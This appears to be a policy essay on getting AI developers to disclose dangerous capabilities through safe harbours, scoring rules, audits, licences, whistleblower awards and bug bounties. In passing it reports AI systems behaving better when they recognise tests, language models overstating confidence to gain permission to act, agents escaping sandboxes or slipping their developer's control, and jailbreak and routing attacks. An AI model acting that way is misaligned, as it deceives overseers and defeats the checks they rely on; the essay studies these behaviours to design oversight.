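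The 2015 Act probably covers a software flaw that a model has found, but not the discovery that the model is good at finding such flaws. The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later, at first for less than three months. As of June 2026, a long renewal had only been proposed. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would extend the Act through fiscal 2035.

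### What victims and the public could lose

The California committee's strongest argument against immunity was that it makes injured people bear losses they aren't responsible for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, to back up a developer's other duties. Barring the use of reports in lawsuits is easier to defend, because without that protection there might be no report for victims to use, so they lose something only when the developer would have reported anyway.

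That defence works only if the underlying facts stay available. If DuPont could have made its blood tests secret by attaching them to a report, Robert Bilott might never have obtained them. People should be able to use a protected report to find evidence, but not quote it in court. Any log the report describes should remain as easy to demand as before.

Protection can also encourage labs to bury findings. A lab might report 400 trivial anomalies with one serious ability on page 212, then claim it told the regulator everything. It might also move its frankest risk analysis into the protected report and leave only bland summaries in its ordinary files. The law can prevent the first tactic by protecting only findings that the report states prominently. It can prevent the second by requiring labs to keep ordinary records of their tests and launch decisions, whatever they write for the regulator.

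Finally, protection can last longer than it is needed. Unlike the Year 2000 Act, a law covering dangerous capabilities would have no obvious end date. Industry will probably defend a safe harbour long after reporting has become routine, so the law needs an expiry date that forces a new vote. But an expiry date can interrupt protection by accident, as happened when the 2015 Act lapsed in 2025. Reports that developers have already filed should therefore stay protected after the law ends, as information shared before the lapse did under the 2015 Act.

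### Clauses to check

- The developer must report within a fixed time, such as seven days, counted from when any employee records the finding, and before an outsider raises it.
- The first page must state each serious finding, the model version and the test set-up. A finding that the report omits or obscures gets no protection.
- The bar on use in court covers the report and drafts written only for it. Logs, emails, code and testimony remain available to victims.
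- Courts may still use the report to decide whether it was false, misleading or late.
- The developer must submit a repair plan within 30 days and meet its deadlines. Harm that occurs after a missed deadline gets no protection.
- Reckless and deliberate conduct gets no protection, and neither does a developer that destroys records.
- Agencies may use the report to warn people, order further tests or postpone a launch.
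- The protection applies to compulsory reports as well as voluntary ones, in both state and federal courts.
- Any immunity depends on reporting and repairing the particular danger, not on publishing general safety documents.
- The protection expires after three years unless the legislature renews it, but continues for reports already filed.
- The regulator publishes yearly counts of reports, repairs and serious findings that auditors discovered first.

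## Asking for probabilities and scoring them

A regulator can learn from a protected report what a model did in a test, but not how likely the model is to cause harm once customers have it. The developer's staff usually have the best-informed opinion on that. Suppose the regulator asks a lab how likely outside testers are to get past a new model's safeguards within 90 days of release. The lab's own team thinks 30%, but the lab answers 5%. An auditor would struggle to prove that the lab lied, because test logs don't record what the team believed. But after 90 days the regulator will know whether the safeguards held, and it can charge the lab according to how accurate the forecast was.

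A *proper scoring rule* is a payment or charge that gives forecasters their best average result when they state what they really believe. A charge proportional to the gap between the forecast and the outcome doesn't do this. Suppose the maximum charge is $100 million and a lab believes its safeguards have a 30% chance of failing. If it reports 30%, it pays $70 million if they fail and $30 million if they hold, which averages $42 million. If it reports 0%, it pays $100 million if they fail and nothing if they hold, which averages only $30 million.

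### The quadratic rule

The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, charges for the square of the gap. A lab that states a probability r pays the stake times (1 − r)² if the event happens, and the stake times r² if it doesn't. If the lab really believes the probability is p, its average charge, as a share of the stake, is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Both sides multiply out to p − 2pr + r². The lab can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on its belief. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the lab expects to pay the least when it reports what it believes. With $100 million at stake, the lab that believes the probability is 30% expects to pay $21 million if it reports 30% and $27.25 million if it reports 5%.

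Even an honest lab pays something, which could discourage labs from forecasting at all. But *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that adding a fixed sum to a proper rule leaves it proper, so the regulator could give every forecaster $25 million. The average charge for an honest forecast is highest at 50%, where it is $25 million, so no honest lab would expect to lose money.

The regulator shouldn't turn the score into a pass or fail. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) warns that a forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score. If the bonus depends on beating a threshold or finishing first, a forecaster who is slightly behind does better with a bold guess than with an honest one.

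The proof also assumes that the lab cares only about its average charge. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule may stop being proper when forecasters dislike risk. Suppose a lab believes an event is 75% likely. An honest forecast costs it $6.25 million if the event happens and $56.25 million if it doesn't, or $18.75 million on average. If it answers 50%, it pays $25 million either way, and a cautious board may prefer that. For unlikely dangers, this caution makes labs overstate the risk, which is safer than understating it.

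The regulator doesn't have to check every forecast. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) observes that proper scoring rules still work when checks are rare, because checking at random multiplies every average charge by the same number. A regulator could therefore ask a lab how likely government testers would be to get its model to do each of 40 dangerous tasks, then run two randomly chosen tests. To keep the incentive as strong as if it ran all 40, it would have to make the charges 20 times larger. A lab that had tested its model weakly would tend to forecast badly and be charged more, so labs would also have a reason to test properly.

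### Rare disasters

The quadratic rule is much less useful for very unlikely disasters. Suppose a lab believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe this year but reports 1 in 10,000. The gap is 0.0009, and its square is 0.00000081. Even with $1 billion at stake, the lie costs the lab only $810 on average, and reporting zero risk would cost it $1,000.

*The problem with the Brier score* gives an example with a more common event, which happens one time in ten. One forecaster says it will never happen, and another gives it a 25% chance. Most people would prefer the 25% forecast, since it at least warns that the event can happen, but the quadratic rule gives the forecast of zero a better average score.

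The logarithmic rule is also proper, and it penalises this kind of error much more heavily. It charges the stake times ln(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows the charges for a stake of one billion dollars when the real risk is 1 in 1,000.

| Stated risk | Charge if disaster happens | Charge if it doesn't | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6.9 billion | $1.0 million | $7.9 million |
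| 1 in 10,000 | $9.2 billion | $0.1 million | $9.3 million |

The lie now costs about $1.4 million on average, more than 1,700 times as much as under the quadratic rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the logarithmic rule when it matters whether a probability is very low or extremely low. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests it for alarm systems, where overconfidence may lead to deaths.

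However, the logarithmic rule depends on a charge that few labs could pay. If the lab has only $5 billion, it is judgment-proof against any larger charge, so after a disaster it loses $5 billion whether it said 1 in 1,000 or zero. In years without a disaster, a forecast of zero saves it $1 million, so it says zero. Lehmann makes the same point about a forecaster asked whether the firm that pays it will go bankrupt. The forecaster can collect only if the firm survives, so it has every reason to predict survival.

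MacKay describes another proper rule, meant for events such as earthquakes. It would charge a lab the stake times the stated risk every year, plus a logarithmic penalty if the disaster happened. With a stake of $1 billion, a lab that stated a risk of 1 in 1,000 would pay $1 million a year, much like an insurance premium, but would still owe a $6.9 billion penalty after a disaster.

Regulators will therefore learn more by asking about events that are common enough to observe and small enough for the lab to survive, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox this quarter or testers defeating a safeguard.

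### When the forecast also decides the launch

So far we have assumed that the lab cares only about its score. If the regulator also uses the forecast to decide whether the model may launch, the lab has a reason to exaggerate its safety. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that any approval rule that separates good cases from bad ones gives some forecasters a reason to lie, and shows how the regulator can account for this.

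Suppose the regulator wants to approve a launch when the chance that the safeguards will hold is above 0.7. Approval is worth $50 million to the lab, and the regulator scores the lab's forecast by the quadratic rule with a stake of $1.25 billion, so approval is worth 0.04 of the stake. If the regulator approves every forecast of 0.7 or more, a lab that puts the chance at 0.55 can claim 0.7, which costs it $28 million on average but gains it $50 million. Every lab that puts the chance above 0.5 therefore gets approval.

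The solution is to raise the bar until a lab at exactly 0.7 would pay as much for the exaggeration as approval is worth. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the *reserve report*. Under the quadratic rule it is

reserve = 0.7 + √(value of approval / stake) = 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9

The regulator then approves only reports of 0.9 or more.

| What the lab believes | Average cost of reporting 0.9 or more | What it reports | Decision |
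|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $200 million | 0.50 | Refused |
| 0.65 | $78 million | 0.65 | Refused |
| 0.75 | $28 million | 0.90 | Approved |
| 0.85 | $3 million | 0.90 | Approved |
| 0.95 | $0 | 0.95 | Approved |

Labs whose true estimate is below 0.7 report it truthfully, because lying would cost them more than the $50 million they would gain. Labs with estimates between 0.7 and 0.9 all claim exactly 0.9. Only labs that the regulator wants to approve anyway exaggerate, so the regulator makes the same decisions it would make if it knew every lab's true estimate. It also doesn't need to know how many labs have dangerous models.

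It does need to know what approval is worth. If the launch is really worth $100 million and the bar stays at 0.9, every lab that believes the probability is above about 0.62 gets approval. The forecasts also mislead anyone else who reads them. A hospital that sees "0.9" may be buying from a lab that believes the probability is 0.71, and an insurer that based a premium on the stated figure would charge too little.

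The bar can't be higher than 1, which limits how valuable approval can be for a given stake. A lab at 0.7 that claims certainty loses, on average, 0.3², or 9%, of the stake compared with reporting 0.7. If approval is worth more than that, some labs below 0.7 will claim certainty to get it, and no bar can separate them from labs above 0.7. The stake must therefore be at least about 11 times the value of approval, or about $556 million for the $50 million launch.

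If the regulator can raise only half that stake, Lovén and Tarkoma suggest approving a random half of the labs that claim certainty, and no others. Halving the chance of approval halves the reward for lying, so labs below 0.7 again tell the truth. A launch lottery would be hard to defend in public, but a restricted release worth half as much to the lab should have the same effect.

A chance of 0.7 is also far too low a standard for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. If the regulator wanted a 0.999 chance of safety, the quadratic rule would need a stake a million times the value of approval, or $50 trillion here. Under the logarithmic rule a bar always exists, but it may be useless in practice. With a stake of $10 billion, the lab would have to state a risk of at most about 1 in 400,000, and would owe about $129 billion if the safeguards failed. The reserve report is therefore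 better suited to moderate risks than to catastrophes.

The regulator could get honest forecasts by changing the payments instead of the bar for approval. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes scoring rules that compensate for an expert's interest in the decision. In Lovén and Tarkoma's version, the lab pays a fee equal to the full value of approval, which is $50 million in this example. The revelation principle guarantees that an honest scheme like this exists. Hospitals and insurers can then use the forecasts, but the regulator's decisions don't improve. A lab also has little reason to apply if it must give up everything it gains from a launch.

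Some experimental evidence suggests that rewarding forecasters for getting approval distorts their forecasts, though it comes from AI models, not companies. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, rewarded language models both for stating their confidence accurately and for getting permission to act. The models overstated their confidence across 540 experimental settings, as the theory predicts, and models from two other families did the same.

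Exaggeration is also hard to detect from outcomes. The number of outcomes a regulator needs grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so detecting an exaggeration one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many. A lab that launches four models a year will not produce enough outcomes for this.

### Declared uses and secret audits

A company can also mislead a regulator about how customers use its product. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers a company that wants a certificate that its AI system fails less than 5% of the time. The company declares what share of requests falls into each kind of work, and the auditor tests the system on that mixture. The company can pass more easily by overstating the share of easy work. deVadoss proposes that the regulator later compare the declaration with real traffic and charge the company by the quadratic rule.

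He proves that, in general, no finite penalty makes the company completely honest. If the company halves a small lie, it gains about half as much but pays only a quarter of the charge, so some lie is always small enough to be worth telling. But a larger penalty makes the lies smaller. Quadrupling the penalty halves the maximum amount of failure that a lie can hide.

deVadoss simulated 500 invented cases, each with eight kinds of work. Without a penalty, companies declared their mixture honestly in only 2% of cases, and systems that really failed too often got a certificate 46% of the time. When the penalty's weight was ten times the value of the certificate, companies were honest in 88% of cases, and bad systems got a certificate only 0.2% of the time, about the same as if every company had been honest.

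An AI system may still recognise a test and behave better during it. deVadoss proposes auditing real use instead. Before the requests arrive, the auditor randomly chooses which ones to check and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the list but prevents the auditor from changing it later. An independent judge then decides whether the system failed on those requests, and the auditor reveals the list. The system can't behave better just on the audited requests, because it can't tell which they are.

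In one of his examples, a system fails 6% of the time in real use but fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. The auditor checks 400 requests and allows at most 11 failures.

| Type of audit | Chance that the system wrongly gets a certificate |
|---|---|
| The system recognises every test | 74% |
| The system recognises half the tests | 9% |
| Secret sample of real requests | 0.2% |

The regulator can also use the secret sample to score the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator must state the system's failure rate and pays a charge set by the quadratic rule. The evaluator does best by stating 6% if the regulator compares the statement with the secret sample, but 2.4% if the regulator compares it with tests that the system always recognises. Scoring against the secret sample would give evaluators a reason to be accurate even when a developer pays them, although the charge would have to outweigh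 the value of keeping the client.

All of deVadoss's data are synthetic, and he tested no language model or working product. The method also fails if the developer controls the judge. A sample of 400 requests is far too small to detect rare misuse. If one request in 100,000 leads to serious harm, the sample has about a 0.4% chance of including such a request.

### Licences that pay by test result

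A regulator can avoid asking for a probability by having developers bet on their own tests. Singh and colleagues describe a scheme in which a developer pays an entry fee for a licence, and the licence's value then depends on the developer's test results. Suppose the regulator wants only models that pass more than 90% of safety tests. The developer pays $10 million for a licence that starts at that value. The value rises by 10% with each passed test and falls by 90% with each failed one.

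| Model's true pass rate | Average value of the licence after ten tests |
|---|---|
| 85% | $6.0 million |
| 90% | $10.0 million |
| 95% | $16.3 million |

A provider expects to make a profit if its pass rate is above 90% and to lose money if it is below. Providers that know their rate is below 90% therefore stay out, and the regulator doesn't have to know which ones they are.

Under some rules, a provider can pass by alternating between failing models. Singh and colleagues prove that licences can keep out every rule-breaker and nobody else if every random mixture of rule-breaking models also breaks the rules and a technical condition on borderline cases holds. The mixture condition is needed because a licence's average value for a mixture lies between its values for the models in it, so if no licence earns back its fee for either of two bad models, none can for a mixture of them. If the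 rules count that mixture as safe, the regulator must either turn it away or let in at least one of the bad models.

A single pass rate causes no trouble, since a mixture of two models that each score below 90% also scores below 90%. But a mixture of two models that each fail a checklist can pass it, for example when the checklist requires a model to refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 75% in hacking.

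| Model | Refusals in biology | Refusals in hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 60% | Fails |
| B | 60% | 100% | Fails |
| Half of requests to A, half to B | 80% | 80% | Passes |

Such a mixture is realistic because companies can already route requests between several models. It may also be less safe than it looks, because an attacker can repeat a hacking request until it reaches model A, which grants 40% of such requests.

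The regulator could treat every mixture of bad models as bad, but it would then reject a single model that refuses 80% of requests in both fields. Or it could replace the checklist with one average and require, say, more than 85%. A, B and the mixture would all fail because they average 80%, but a model that refuses every biology request and only 72% of hacking requests would pass with an average of 86%. For dangers this serious, it is probably better to keep the checklist, inspect the individual models, and accept that the licence fee won't completely separate good models from bad ones.

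Singh and colleagues tried the licences on two image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. The first tended to rely on the background, which the rules forbade, and the second had been trained in a way that reduced this. The second model's licence grew to the maximum value of 250, while the first model's never earned back its fee of 15. This shows the bets can work when the tests measure the right thing. But a lab that had trained its model to recognise the tests would also win its bets.

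### Insurance priced by a survey

A regulator can't wait to see whether the worst disasters happen, and test results reveal only part of the risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that governments insure AI developers against catastrophe, make participation compulsory, and charge a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on how likely a disaster is, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers.

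Trout would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, to reward honest answers. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000. They predict on average that 25% will say yes, and 40% do. Each person who said yes scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, or about 0.47, and each person who said no scores the natural logarithm of 60/75, or about −0.22.

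This can reward honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to agree than a sceptic would. That person should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and so expect a "yes" answer to score well. Scoring doesn't have to wait for a disaster, and a developer can reveal how worried it is without revealing its trade secrets.

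Developers also have a reason to lie, because low estimates reduce their fees. Trout would raise the reward for honesty or ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts. The government would impose fines for collusion and reward people who exposed it.

Even so, a few labs could profit by colluding. Suppose each lab's fee is the average stated risk times $100 billion of damage, and five of the 100 respondents are labs. If everyone says 1 in 1,000, each lab pays about $100 million. Now suppose the five labs agree to say zero. Even if the government ignores a lab's own answer when setting its fee, the other four labs' answers cut that fee by about $4 million. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this, as long as most respondents were honest.

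Theory is only partly reassuring about larger conspiracies. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) studies peer prediction, a related method that pays people for how well their answers predict other people's. It finds that collusion can be profitable only when the colluding group is large enough, which supports Trout's plan to outnumber the labs. But *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that in a large class of such schemes, honesty can never earn people more than certain agreements to swap labels, in which everyone says "low" when they mean "high".

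The evidence from experiments is also thin. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that governments shouldn't rely on them yet. Most supposed tests of the truth serum told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how. That alone can work well. In one study, people asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, but those who had to pay gave only 44%. A third group, told that honest answers would earn the most, said 47%. But an AI lab's lawyers would probably check the formula rather than trust that claim. In an experiment with peer prediction, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people on a flat fee were more truthful.

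The serum's more basic weakness is that it rewards opinions that other people turn out to share, and almost nobody else knows about a hidden finding. Suppose a lab has privately discovered a serious danger. It expects 5% of experts to say the risk is high, and the experts predict the same share. "High" then scores the logarithm of 5/5 and "low" scores the logarithm of 95/95, both of which are zero. The serum therefore gives the lab no reason to prefer either answer, while the insurance fee gives it a reason to say "low".

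A regulator that can check even a few answers should probably do that instead of using peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared random checks alone with random checks combined with peer prediction. Under fairly natural conditions, the combination needed at least as many checks as checking alone to make honesty the best choice.

For questions that nobody can check in time, *reciprocal scoring* is simpler to explain than the truth serum. It pays forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. Lehmann describes a trial with 1,284 people recruited online, in which reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by scoring against real outcomes. However, the skilled group had no stake in the answers. A government would have to find forecasters who also had no stake and who knew what was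 happening inside the labs.

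## Paying insiders and outsiders who reveal findings

The truth serum fails for a hidden finding because almost nobody outside the lab knows about it. But the engineers who ran the test do know, and any of them can report it. Suppose audits alone give a 10% chance of discovery, ten employees know about the $50 million finding, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so

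q = 1 − 0.90 × 0.74 ≈ 34%

The penalty needed to deter the lab from hiding the finding then falls from $500 million to about $150 million. If each employee's chance of reporting rises to 6%, the required penalty falls to about $97 million.

The calculation treats the ten as independent, which is optimistic because they work together and own shares in the same company. The lab can also tell fewer people. If only four know, q is about 20%, but fewer people can help repair the model.

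### The smallest award that covers a lost career

An employee who reports risks losing a job and perhaps a career. Let L be what that would cost, k the chance that it happens, and w the chance that the report leads to a fine the government actually collects. An employee who cares only about the average result needs an award of at least

award = kL / w

For an engineer who would lose four years' salary at $500,000 a year and $8 million in unvested shares, L is $10 million. If k is 80% and w is 50%, the smallest sufficient award is $16 million, or 6.4% of a $250 million fine.

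A percentage of a small fine can't cover this loss. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so even a 30% award would be only $300,000. California Assembly staff noted that legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, but 30% of $10 million would still have been just $3 million. For a 30% award to reach $16 million, the fine has to be at least $53 million.

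Real employees will often want more than the formula gives. The engineer in the example has a 50% chance of getting no award after reporting. Cases also take years, and someone who discounts future money by 10% a year would need about $26 million if the award took five years. Reducing k may therefore be cheaper than raising the award. If an anonymous channel cut the chance of losing the job to 20%, an award of $4 million would be enough.

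Awards based on the fine can also encourage employees to delay reporting. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act drafted in June 2026, the maximum fine grows by $2 million for each day the developer stays silent. An employee entitled to 20% could gain up to $400,000 a day by waiting, unless a colleague reported first. The award should therefore be based on the fine that would have applied soon after the employee learned of the finding.

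### Do cash awards work?

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the securities regulator did. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers, and healthcare companies do much of their business with the government. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in healthcare, against 14% in industries where they had little prospect of an award. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

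Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that money made the difference. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used a better test in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). American appeals courts cover different regions, and some of their rulings made awards under the same Act easier or harder to win. Where rulings strengthened the incentives, people filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer and joined or settled a larger share of the cases. That share should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted baseless claims.

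The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known award programme. People whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receive between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026), and those for 2026 come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

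| Fiscal year | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The awards behind this average are very uneven. Wang reports that by August 2026 three people had received nearly 90% of that year's award money, one of them $50 million, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. The engineer in the example would lose money on most of these awards.

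Three details of the programme matter for AI. First, it pays awards only from money the SEC has collected. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower who had saved the staff a great deal of time received nothing because the SEC had not collected anything. People who informed on an AI start-up that couldn't pay its fine would also receive nothing. Second, the SEC reduces some awards because of the whistleblower's conduct. In 2025 it reduced eight for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Third, the SEC has to review a large number of tips. It received about 27,000 that year, including about 12,000 from two people.

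An AI lab's employee might qualify for an SEC award if the lab misled investors about a finding. But hiding a finding from a safety regulator isn't securities fraud in itself, so a general award scheme for AI needs its own duty to report and large fines.

### Laws that protect without paying

California's SB 53 is the main American law that protects AI employees who report dangers, but it pays them no award. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of the Act. For dangers that break no law, it protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a dangerous ability while fixing a training program may not qualify. Contractors don't qualify because legislators removed them from the bill.

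The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition, as given in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers expert-level help with biological weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. An employee who reported that a model writes working cyberattacks at a user's request might therefore have no protection, even if the attacks could do a billion dollars of damage.

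Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must give the person who reported a monthly update and its officers and directors a quarterly summary. This makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a finding. Employees who win a retaliation lawsuit can also recover lawyers' fees.

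U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with support from both parties. It would cover contractors and both current and former employees. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages. No employment contract could take those rights away. The bill offers no award for reporting either.

In July 2026, when Congress had not passed the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analysed its gaps in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill protects reports that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and the employer could point to any response as a defence. The bill doesn't clearly protect outside evaluators who test a lab's model. It is also unclear whether the bill would compensate people for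 unvested shares. If the engineer in the example won after four years, double back pay would come to $4 million before interest, while the shares were worth $8 million. Gitau and colleagues also propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation.

State legislators have proposed similar protections. The Colorado General Assembly considered a bill with monthly updates and a right to sue, and the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would combine whistleblower protection with published safety plans. One AI-related bill, the *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, would pay informants, but for reporting illegal chip exports rather than dangerous models. According to Congress.wiki, it would set aside 10–30% of certain fines for awards and running costs.

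### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three published a letter a week later denying they had mishandled sensitive information.

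The next day, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

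Neither side has published the disputed messages, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used a rule as a pretext. Neither side says the three revealed a hidden capability finding. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for exposing dangers, but it shows that an employee whose work includes talking to an evaluator can lose their job over how they do it.

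Existing protections might not have helped even if the researchers' account is entirely true. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*. The federal bill adds Congress and other regulators. Neither lists private evaluators such as METR. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators, and labs could state in writing what employees may share with them.

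Fear could lower q substantially. In the opening example, if the dismissals halved each employee's chance of reporting from 3% to 1.5%, q would fall from 34% to about 23%. The penalty needed to deter hiding would rise from about $150 million to about $220 million.

Officials could also question employees directly, so that nobody has to volunteer. In 2024, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, proposed that the US Commerce Department interview lab employees every quarter, choosing them from a staff list. If ten of a lab's 500 employees know about a finding and officials interview 50 at random, they have about a 65% chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. The lab would also struggle to identify the informant among 50 people. But some of those who know will lie or say nothing, so the interviews would work best if employees who answer truthfully are protected.

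### Bounties for outsiders

Outsiders can find a dangerous ability by testing the public version of a model or by being attacked. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the company's claim that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August timeline, OpenAI instead attributed the discovery to an internal alert.

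Companies have long paid *bug bounties*, which are rewards for reporting software flaws. AI developers now pay similar bounties, mostly for *jailbreaks*, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The terms below come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Programme | What it pays for | Maximum or stated reward | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
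| OpenAI, biology | One jailbreak that gets GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions | $25,000 | Approved experts who sign a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic, biology | New jailbreaks that work on a set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 | Approved or invited experts who sign a secrecy agreement |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, data leaks and stolen models, but not jailbreaks | $20,000 | – |

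These bounties test whether safeguards hold. They don't cover dangerous things the model could do beyond the developer's own list of questions. A bounty for capability findings would pay for showing that a model could do something dangerous that its developer had not reported.

Whoever runs a bounty scheme first has to decide who may claim a reward. There is good reason to exclude strangers from a biology bounty, because contestants will try to extract instructions for making pathogens from the model. But a developer that chooses the contestants can leave out its most persistent critics. A regulator could vet contestants instead, and could let many more people enter hacking bounties.

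A second team should then verify the claim by repeating the work, so the contestant should provide the full transcripts, the tools used and the exact model version. An unannounced model update can make verification impossible. Abraham and Bucknall describe a DeepSeek model name that has stayed the same since May 2024 while the company replaced the model behind it several times. The rules should therefore require the developer to keep the reported version available until the second team has finished.

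The success rate a bounty requires also matters. OpenAI's general safety bounty generally requires a problem to be reproducible at least half the time. An attack that works only 2% of the time would fail that test, yet someone who can try it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. Running it 300 times would almost certainly produce a success and would cost about $3,000 at the UK AI Security Institute's average of about $10 a run. The verifier should measure the chance of success within a realistic number of attempts and report how many it made.

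A reward must be large enough to make up for the risk of finding nothing. If a month's work is worth $20,000 to a skilled researcher and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the reward must be at least $200,000. A $25,000 reward would attract only researchers who put their chances at 80% or more, or who enjoy the work or want the recognition. OpenAI's general safety bounty had paid for only six reports when the post appeared, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but small rewards and little publicity could also explain it.

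### When a bounty buys silence

Secrecy agreements have a real use, since a published jailbreak might help someone make a weapon. They can also protect the developer from exposure.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an outsider will find the hidden $50 million ability and publish it, leading auditors to the log that proves the developer knew. With a $250 million penalty, hiding the ability costs the developer $75 million on average, so it reports the ability. The developer then offers $25,000 to anyone who finds the ability and signs a secrecy agreement with no exception for regulators. If two-thirds of those who would have published accept, the chance of exposure falls to 10% and the average penalty to $25 million. The developer then hides the ability again, and the bounties cost it $5,000 on average.

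Every verified bounty report should therefore go to the regulator at the same time as to the developer. The confidentiality agreement can cover the dangerous details for as long as they remain dangerous, but it should let the researcher say that a serious finding exists once the developer has had time to respond, perhaps 90 days. Gitau and colleagues want to copy an SEC rule that stops employers from using confidentiality agreements to impede reports. The same rule could apply to bounties.

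### Safe harbours and a shared reporting centre

Researchers outside bounty programmes may still fear a lawsuit, because a developer's terms of service may forbid automated data collection or reverse engineering. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbour, under which developers would promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken published testing rules. Developers would also let people report flaws anonymously and discuss the repair.

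A voluntary promise depends on the developer's goodwill, and a promise not to sue doesn't stop a developer from closing a critic's account. Abraham and Bucknall propose a regulatory safe harbour for public-interest benchmarking, which a developer couldn't withdraw after an embarrassing result. Such a rule should bar lawsuits and protect access, but it should not protect people who attack other customers or publish dangerous instructions.

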